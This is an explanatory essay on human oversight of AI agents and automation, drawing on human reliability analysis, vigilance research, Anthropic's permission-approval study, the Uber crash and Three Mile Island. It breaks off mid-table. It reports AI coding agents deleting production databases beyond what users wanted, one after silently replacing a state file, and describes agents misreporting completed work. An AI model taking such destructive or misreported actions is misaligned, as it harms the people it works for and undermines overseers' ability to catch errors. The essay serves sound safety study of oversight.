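The third failure happened within about an hour. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who writes as alexeyondata, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Fortune (2026) attributes the loss of the database to a small setup mistake on a new laptop: Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as if it did not exist.

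Grigorev first noticed a problem when Terraform was creating a long list of new resources for a system that already existed. He questioned the agent and cancelled the operation. He then told the agent to delete the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform, and Grigorev didn't notice. He did see the agent's message that it would clean up with Terraform's "destroy" command, and thought the plan sensible. He learned what the command had deleted only when he found the course website down.

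Grigorev therefore had a warning and a chance to object, but he did not know the one fact that would have made the danger clear. The deletion also removed the automatic backups he could see. Amazon's support staff found a copy hidden from him and restored it about 24 hours later.

PocketOS also got its data back after an agent deleted its database in nine seconds. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway, which hosted the database, allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard but none for the API call the agent used. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both, so an operator who learns of such a deletion the next morning can still reverse it.

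## How do engineers put a number on human error?

An operator who gets a warning in time may still misread it, dismiss it or press the wrong button. Human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering developed largely for nuclear plants, estimates how often such errors happen. To calculate the risk of an accident, analysts multiply the chance that a pump fails by the chance that the crew then fails to start the spare, so they need a probability for the crew as well as for the pump.

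Alan Swain began publishing the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1963, and Swain and H. E. Guttmann turned it into a handbook in 1983. An analyst using THERP splits a job into small steps, such as reading a meter or turning a switch, and looks up an error probability for each. The probability of getting one step of a short written procedure wrong, for example, is 1 in 1,000. In the handbook, the chance that a crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event drops from certainty within the first minute to 1 in 10 at 20 minutes, 1 in 100 at 30 minutes and 1 in 1,000 at an hour.

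THERP was arguably the first method of its kind, according to *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024). Analysts still use its numbers, often for industries and technology very different from a 1983 control room. But a full THERP analysis takes a lot of training and time. Researchers simplified it first in 1987 and then in SPAR-H, which appeared in 1995 and reached its current form in 2005, according to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007).

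### SPAR-H step by step

A SPAR-H analyst first decides whether a task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from working out what the alarms mean to deciding to act. Under ordinary conditions it fails with a probability of 0.01, which is THERP's figure for 30 minutes. An action, such as pressing a button, fails with a probability of 0.001, which matches a 1975 estimate of how often people operate a switch by mistake. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out, because people rarely act without some thought. A response that includes both therefore fails about 1.1% of the time under ordinary conditions.

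The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower the human error probability. Each rating has a multiplier. These are the main adverse ratings on the 2005 worksheets:

| Factor | Adverse condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Less than the task requires | Certain failure | Certain failure |
| Available time | Barely enough | 10 | 10 |
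| Stress | Extreme | 5 | 5 |
| Complexity | High | 5 | 5 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 | 3 |
| Procedures | None available | 50 | 50 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading | 50 | 50 |
| Displays and controls | Poor | 10 | 10 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded, for example by fatigue | 5 | 5 |
| Work processes | Poor, for example a bad shift handover | 2 | 5 |

Favourable ratings have multipliers below 1. For example, having far more time than the task requires can give a multiplier of 0.1 or even 0.01.

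Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to adjust only for factors that clearly affect the task and that they know enough about to judge. Every other factor gets a multiplier of 1. This convention is risky for a new kind of job. If a company has never studied how tired its operators get, the analyst enters the same number as for operators who are well rested.

Next, the analyst multiplies the nominal probability by all the factors. Suppose the on-call engineer who watches the server agent is near the end of a long shift. An alert leaves barely enough time for diagnosis (10), the engineer is tired (5) and the dashboard is poor (10). The combined multiplier is 500, and 0.01 × 500 = 5, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H includes a correction for such cases:

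> probability of failure = (nominal × multiplier) / (nominal × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

In this case the correction gives 0.01 × 500 / (0.01 × 499 + 1) = 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83. The engineer would fail to diagnose the fault in time about five times out of six. The correction multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result stays below 1 however large the multiplier is. The nominal odds are 1 to 99, and 500 times that is 500 to 99, or 500 failures in 599 attempts. Mistakes in pressing the stop button add almost nothing to the total, since even a tired engineer makes them only 0.5% of the time.

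The 2005 worksheets call for the correction when three or more factors are adverse. Whaley and colleagues apply it when the result would otherwise exceed 1. Either rule can produce strange results. If the engineer were well rested, only the time and the dashboard would be adverse, and 0.01 × 100 is exactly 1. Neither rule would then trigger the correction, so the rested engineer would be certain to fail while the tired one failed 83% of the time. Analysts can avoid this by applying the formula in every case, as in this table:

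| Conditions | Chance that diagnosis fails |
|---|---|
| Scarce time, tired engineer, poor dashboard | 83% |
| Same, but with a rested engineer | 50% |
| Same, but with enough time | 34% |
| Same, but with an ordinary dashboard | 34% |
| Tired engineer, but enough time and an ordinary dashboard | 5% |

A company acting on these figures would address the lack of time and the dashboard before the shift rota. It would also have to check that the two are separate problems, because Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one problem twice. If time is short only because the dashboard is hard to read, the analyst should count just one of them, which lowers the estimate from 83% to 34%.

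In the last two steps, the analyst adjusts for dependence between failures and checks that the final probability is not implausibly low. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for any single task. They point out that a man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a heart attack in any given hour. An error estimate that low would have to include the chance that the operator collapses during the task.

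### Where the multipliers come from

Many of the multipliers are based on judgment. In 1995, SPAR-H's developers had little evidence on fitness for duty, so they chose a cautious multiplier of 25. The multiplier for a tired operator is now 5. With the old multiplier, the engineer's chance of failure would be 96%. The developers had no direct data on poor teamwork, and gave it a multiplier of 10 because they thought it was comparable to poor training or missing procedures. When they added favourable ratings in 1999, they again relied on expert judgment. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may overlap and that their effects may not multiply in the way the method requires.

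Nobody has tested these multipliers for the oversight of AI. Skogstad and colleagues think analysts could fit an AI system into the existing factors by treating it as part of the display, a source of complexity or something operators need training for. But the method's developers did not set the values with such systems in mind, and an analysis can go out of date when the AI changes. Skogstad and colleagues are especially concerned about jobs in which a person rarely acts but must occasionally take control, because analysts can easily be too optimistic about them. An analyst who rated the conditions in Anthropic's approval study as ordinary would have predicted that testers would miss about 1% of the dangerous commands, but they missed 86%.

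### Separating lateness from error

SPAR-H handles time crudely. It assigns a 10% chance of failure to an operator with exactly enough time for a diagnosis, and a 100% chance to one who is a few seconds short. The chance of failure rises more gradually as time runs short in the newest American method, the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022. The method was developed to analyse situations that older methods did not cover, such as the use of emergency equipment.

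An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA divides a response into five functions: detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, and coordinating with other teams. The analyst also considers 20 factors instead of eight. One is how transparent the system is to the people who run it, which is also a concern with AI. The analyst then estimates two probabilities. The first is the probability that the operator runs out of time, which the analyst finds by comparing the spread of times the task might take with the spread of times that might be available. The second is the probability that the operator makes an error despite having enough time.

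With five minutes available and an average response time of four, the server engineer in the earlier example was too late 24% of the time. If the engineer also makes an error in 5% of on-time responses, the chance of success is 0.76 × 0.95, or 72%, so the response fails 28% of the time. Training that halved the error rate would lower the failure rate only to 26%, because most failures come from lateness.

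### When two people check the same thing

Companies often respond to human error by adding a second reviewer. Suppose two people review an AI agent's changes, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same bad change only 1% of the time. But if whatever fooled the first reviewer also tends to fool the second, the figure is higher. Engineers call this dependence: one check is likelier to fail when another has failed. THERP has five levels of it, which SPAR-H also uses:

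| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

The formulas for the middle column use the second reviewer's usual miss rate, *p*. They are (1 + 6*p*)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + *p*)/2 for high dependence. At high dependence, even a second reviewer who usually misses nothing would miss half of what the first missed. Replacing the second reviewer with someone ten times as accurate would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.5% to about 5%, while making the two original reviewers independent would lower it to 1%.

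The analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. Whaley and colleagues trace dependence to mindset, a mistaken idea of the situation that persists from one task to the next. Dependence is more likely when the same people do both tasks, close together in time and in the same place, with no new information in between. New information from any source can break the mindset. In their example, a checker who knows and trusts the operator and doesn't use a form is probably not independent.

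Whaley and colleagues also warn against assuming dependence everywhere. Two separate tasks in the same emergency are usually independent unless a shared misunderstanding connects them, and SPAR-H's special rule for extra checkers applies only to people who look over the operator's shoulder. Reviewers of an AI agent are often in a similar position to those checkers. If two reviewers read the same summary the agent wrote, an error in it can mislead both of them. Giving one reviewer the raw list of commands would probably help more than adding a third person who reads the same summary.

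### A person and an AI as a pair

The same arithmetic applies when one of the checkers is an AI. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) criticises LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models spot laboratory hazards. Its developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy, partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that the figure that matters is how many hazards both the person and the AI miss.

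Suppose a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. For a tired researcher who spots only 50%, adding the AI cuts the miss rate even more, from 50% to 15%. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is good evidence that human-AI pairs can help, though it doesn't show that their errors were independent.

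Radpour is right about what to measure, but the 6% is a best case because the calculations leave out correlated errors, which Radpour calls the most dangerous case. Under THERP's formulas, the pair would miss 8% of hazards at moderate dependence and 13% at high dependence. Both rates are still lower than the researcher's alone.

The outcome can be worse if the researcher acts on every warning but searches less carefully when the AI gives none. The AI misses 30% of hazards. If the researcher overlooks two-thirds of those, the pair misses 20% of all hazards, the same as the researcher working alone. If the researcher overlooks more than two-thirds, the AI has made the laboratory less safe. A useful benchmark would therefore have to record what people do when the AI gives no warning.

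### Why an alarm response usually earns a tenfold credit

In the process industries, analysts usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm cuts a risk by at most a factor of ten. If a tank would overflow once in ten years without intervention, they assume that an alarm and an operator reduce that to once in 100 years at best. In HSE's terms, the alarm and operator together may fail on one demand in ten, meaning one in ten of the times they are needed.

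Part of the reason is that equipment failures count against the function too. Suppose the sensor, alarm and valve together fail on 3% of demands. SPAR-H's multipliers then give these results for the whole function:

| Operator's condition | Operator fails | Whole function fails | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1% | 4.1% | 25-fold |
| Tired | 5.5% | 8.3% | 12-fold |
| Rested, with a poor display | 10.1% | 12.8% | 8-fold |

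A company can therefore expect about a tenfold reduction when conditions are less than ideal. A hundredfold reduction would require the whole function to fail on no more than 1% of demands, and even in ordinary conditions with perfect equipment, an operator fails slightly more often than that.

Another reason for caution is that the operator depends on an alarm that often comes from the plant's ordinary control system, which may be what has failed. IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction credited to such a system to a factor of ten. A company could try to justify a larger claim by calculating a very low human error probability, but HSE warns that these calculations require expertise and that people can make mistakes in them.

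Engineers can credit an operator with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and only when the working conditions justify it. If the server agent develops a dangerous fault once a month, the company would expect about one harmful incident a year with the full tenfold credit. It should expect ten if the engineer is tired, has little time and relies on a poor dashboard.

### Should people count as components at all?

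Some critics accept the idea of an error probability but doubt the numbers. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) names two frequent complaints, that analysts treat human performance inconsistently and that methods rest on different assumptions, which can change the results. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgment among the field's main limitations.

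The most ambitious test of the methods took place at a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. In the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), real crews handled simulated emergencies while analysts predicted which actions would go wrong and why. Organisations from ten countries took part. The emergencies included a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of the water supply that cools the reactor, with some versions more complex than others. The study compared 14 analyses, including two by separate teams using SPAR-H, with what the crews did. Predictions for the same action varied between analyses. The study recommends that analysts do more to describe how a crew would behave and why, as well as calculating a number, and that developers combine the strengths of different methods.

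Simulator trials can show whether analysts correctly identify the hardest actions, but they can't confirm very small probabilities. Even if one crew in ten fails at a task, there is a 35% chance that ten crews in a row will succeed. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000 takes at least hundreds of trials. Software companies can collect such data more easily than nuclear plants because they can insert harmless test faults into an operator's ordinary work. Until they do, SPAR-H's estimates are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many accidents a design will have.

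Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a deeper criticism. She treats the operator as a controller who acts on a mental model of the process, and holds that accidents can happen when this model doesn't match the real state of the process, even if no component has failed. When staff at Knight Capital removed the new code from seven working servers, for example, they were making a reasonable repair for the fault they thought they had. A designer could not have learned from an error probability that the staff needed to see which code each server was running.

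Newer work on human reliability has adopted some of this. In IDHEAS-ECA, "understanding" means fitting information into a mental model, and Whaley and colleagues explain dependence in similar terms. But an analyst can only estimate the probability of a failure that somebody has already identified, and SPAR-H includes no guidance on how to identify one. Leveson's approach is better suited to finding out what operators need to know, but a regulator deciding whether a plant may run still needs an estimate of how often operators will fail.

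Erik Hollnagel, who devised a human reliability method in 1998, later argued that error rates leave out the accidents people prevent. Xiao and colleagues report that experts attribute between 50% and 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry, and that the American road safety agency attributes 94% of crashes to driver error. Neither figure includes accidents that people prevented. Suppose an AI agent develops 100 dangerous faults a year, each of which would cause an accident if nobody stopped it. Its operator stops 90, misses 10 and causes 5 other accidents by interrupting work that should have continued. All 15 accidents involve human error, but there would have been 100 without the operator.

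Human reliability analysis counts some of these successes, since an operator who fails on 10% of occasions gets credit for the other 90%. It leaves out rescues that nobody planned, such as when Amazon support staff found a copy of the course database that its owner could not see. A company could measure more of the operator's contribution by running the same faults with and without an operator and comparing the total harm, including any that the operator causes.

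## What do fatigue, repetition and rare faults do to a person who watches?

In SPAR-H, fatigue is a single condition that multiplies an operator's error probability by five. But people use the word "fatigue" for at least five problems with different causes. An operator may be short of sleep, which is the only one of these problems that a good night's sleep cures. They may have watched a quiet screen for too long, or approved so many harmless requests that they no longer read them. They may miss a fault because such faults almost never happen, or because they have lost the skill to recognise one.

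| Problem | Cause | When it appears | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Short or broken sleep | From the start of a shift | Sleep |
| Vigilance decrement | Unbroken watching for occasional signals | Usually within half an hour | A break, or feedback on performance |
| Habituation to prompts | Many similar requests, nearly all harmless | Within dozens of requests | Fewer requests |
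| Rarity | Faults that almost never occur | Once the operator knows what to expect | More frequent signals |
| Loss of skill | A machine that does the work | Disputed | Practice |

### Sleep loss and long watches

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes arousal, the body's general state of wakefulness, from vigilance, the ability to keep monitoring for rare but critical events. Vigilance depends on arousal, so a drowsy operator monitors poorly. But a well-rested operator's vigilance also declines during a watch, and limiting working hours does not prevent that decline.

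The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated this decline for Britain's Royal Air Force, whose airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched. In experiments he published in 1948, volunteers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, the hand moved once a second and made about 12 double jumps every half hour, or one in 150 steps.

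Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews. Later studies found that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it comes in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. Half an hour is too short to make up for lost sleep, so the break must have restored something else. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that a company gains little by telling its operators to stay alert.

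Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Many use signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, or how well a person can tell signals from normal events, and the criterion, or how much evidence the person wants before reporting a signal. The measure of sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence from a signal and from a normal event, in standard deviations.

Suppose an operator catches 80% of faults at the start of a shift and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal events. An hour later, the operator catches only 57% of faults. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, any of these three changes could explain the drop:

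| Change in the operator | Faults caught | False alarms | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of shift) | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Wants more evidence before reporting | 57% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Can no longer distinguish faults as well | 57% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Looks away or daydreams 29% of the time | 57% | 3.5% | 2.5 while watching |

Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when one pair of researchers found that observers became more reluctant to report signals and another pair found that they lost sensitivity. The more recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review mostly support growing reluctance and lapses of attention. The difference matters because a louder alarm might reach an operator who has looked away, but it won't help one who saw the fault and decided not to report it.

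Most of this evidence comes from simple tasks such as spotting a brighter flash, while an engineer reading an AI agent's log has to think about what each command does. Experiments with more complex displays gave conflicting results. In some, detection barely declined over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout. The half-hour figure is therefore a reasonable warning for operators of AI systems, but not a measured limit on their work.

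### Why people miss rare faults

Rare faults can be easier to miss, even at the start of a watch. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, observers caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, so they seem to have become more cautious about reporting one.

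That caution is partly rational. Suppose an operator catches 80% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of normal events. If half of all events are faults, 94% of the operator's alarms are correct, but if only one event in 1,000 is a fault, just 1.6% of the alarms are correct. An operator whose suspicions are wrong 98% of the time will learn to dismiss them.

Whether operators should dismiss alarms depends on the stakes. If 1.6% of alarms are correct, raising an alarm is worthwhile when missing a fault does more than about 60 times as much harm as a false alarm. Losing a company's live database is easily that much worse. But operators deal with false alarms every day and with the harm from a missed fault perhaps once in a career, so they learn to dismiss alarms even when the stakes justify checking them.

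Expectations from training can persist. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first practised with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare. This is one argument for planting test faults in an operator's work.

People also detect fewer signals, and more slowly, when normal events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. If an agent works twice as fast, its operator may therefore notice a smaller share of its faults and have less time to respond to each one.

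### Approving the same request again and again

A person who approves an agent's actions can learn to say yes without reading the requests if yes is almost always the right answer. This can happen even though having to answer every request ought to keep them more engaged than Mackworth's volunteers, who had nothing to do between signals.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, in which paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and a classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Approving a dangerous command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

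The decline looks like habituation, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts in a session. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, and others may not have recognised the danger or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. The published results don't separate these explanations.

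The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who approve every prompt instantly get through more of them, so careless testers could be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. A better test would use people who all complete long sessions and choose at random whether each one sees the dangerous command early or late.

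Anthropic's figures also show how often people and the classifier caught the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if the two checks had been independent. Together, a tester and the classifier would have missed 10.4% of the commands, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. Six is a small number, but these testers seem to have mostly caught commands that the classifier would have blocked anyway.

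Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer without interruption, so its choice of test deserves scrutiny. The sample is large enough that chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The choice of commands is a bigger concern, because they were clearly dangerous and real mistakes can be subtler. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account of the classifier, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

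Some of those 52 cases were found because an employee refused the action, so attentive people do catch agents' mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. It also reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A high catch rate means little without a figure like that, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

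Anthropic's usage data are hard to interpret. The 97% approval rate for individual requests doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject far more plans (39%), but this may be because they want the agent to do something different, not because the plans are unsafe. Even so, people may engage more when a request gives them a real choice.

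The share of users who avoid permission prompts altogether is better evidence of habituation. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own settings, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

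No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. Mitchell and colleagues review research in which experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These studies support the idea that review is often shallow, but they don't provide a comparable catch rate. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that human approval can be a very weak safeguard, but it is a poor estimate of how well an engineer would guard their own company's database.

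### Skills that go unused

Operators can also lose practice, and with it the skill they need in an emergency. Bainbridge described this irony of automation, which Mitchell and colleagues summarise as a loss of both skill and awareness of the situation.

Suppose an engineer used to fix 200 server faults a year. An AI agent now fixes 196 and leaves the four it cannot solve. The engineer gets one-fiftieth of the practice, and the remaining faults are harder than the old average. The engineer also knows less about the current state of the servers, because the agent made most of the recent changes. New engineers may be even worse off. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the basic skills.

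Medicine offers a way to test this because doctors can work with an AI tool on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and afterwards the date determined whether it was on or off.

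Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software (145 of 648). The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they used the software, while they used it and after they stopped. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the levels are not comparable with the Polish ones, but the changes are:

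| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The middle column raises a doubt about the Polish result. Doctors using the software found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. If the software helps, as trials suggest, something else may have lowered detection both with and without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that a heavier workload might explain the decline. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists.

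The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found a decline. The largest drops came at the centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and the second period lasted only about three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. They suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a doctor might recover quickly once they knew the software was gone for good.

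The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The software didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it. For those doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after exposure were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This result is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but it is consistent with a smaller one.

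*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether doctors perform worse without AI after using it. The case for rapid deskilling is therefore weak. Neither study tests what happens to doctors who use the software for years and then have to work without it, which is closer to the situation Bainbridge described.

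### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Even a rested, skilled operator who has just started a shift can fail to check the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A related term, "automation complacency", means paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. Operators can miss rare faults even when looking for them, and complacency makes these faults harder to catch because operators stop looking.

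The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on research into complacency, including a 2010 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, to explain a death in Tempe, Arizona. Studies have found complacency among operators in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation. They also show that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so making a machine more reliable can make its operator more likely to miss the failures that still occur.

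On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was travelling at 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). Its operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
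| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the woman |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would be able to notice her |
| 1.2 | The system concludes that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, but the system does not brake hard because it can no longer prevent the crash |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

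The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) and killed her. The system had classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber had built in the one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act if the danger was real.

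The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the drive looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB ruled out tiredness because she had had time to sleep seven hours the night before and more than 12 on each of the two previous nights. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Her attention also didn't fade gradually during a long watch, because the show was playing from the start. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had probably learned to expect nothing to happen.

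The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That is little time, since mean response times averaged 2.72 seconds in the takeover experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined. However, an operator whose hands were already over the wheel should have been faster than most of those drivers.

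Uber had removed other protections that could have compensated for an inattentive operator. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Engineers at the two companies feared that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver had done nothing, the automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

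Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had recorded what the system did, and Uber thought a new tablet made this easy enough for the driver to do. But the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who would notice if she watched television.

The company did little to check on the operators it relied on. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at them. The company had no safety division, no safety plan and no dedicated policy on fatigue beyond a memo telling supervisors that tired operators could go home. The operator had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

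The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put a second operator back in each car. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

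## What gets lost between the machine and the operator?

A rested, skilled and attentive operator can still be wrong about a system if its display is misleading. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. No instrument measured the valve's position, and a light on the control panel showed only whether the control system was signalling the valve to open. When that signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

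*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described how other evidence also failed to reach the crew. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for some time, so the operators were used to high readings there. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The leak stopped only after a supervisor who had just come in suggested closing a backup valve.

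### Four ways to lose a message

Communication between a machine and its operator runs through a channel, which can omit a message, delay it, distort it or bury it among others. All four happened at Three Mile Island. Instructions travelling from the operator to the machine can fail in the same ways:

| Fault | From machine to operator | From operator to machine |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An agent doesn't mention that a file was missing | An instruction leaves out the one folder that must stay |
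| Delay | An alert arrives after the deletion | A stop command waits for the current step to finish |
| Distortion | A report lists three completed changes when there were two | The agent takes "remove the duplicates" to include the originals |
| Burial | A warning sits among 97 unread emails, as at Knight Capital | A crucial limit sits deep in a long set of instructions |

The Three Mile Island light distorted the message by presenting an intention as a fact. The same thing can happen whenever a system reports the command it sent without checking the result. Suppose the server agent from the earlier examples has to back up a database before changing it. The engineer might see any of these messages:

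| Message | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| "Backing up the database" | The agent intends to make a backup |
| "Backup command accepted" | Another program received the command |
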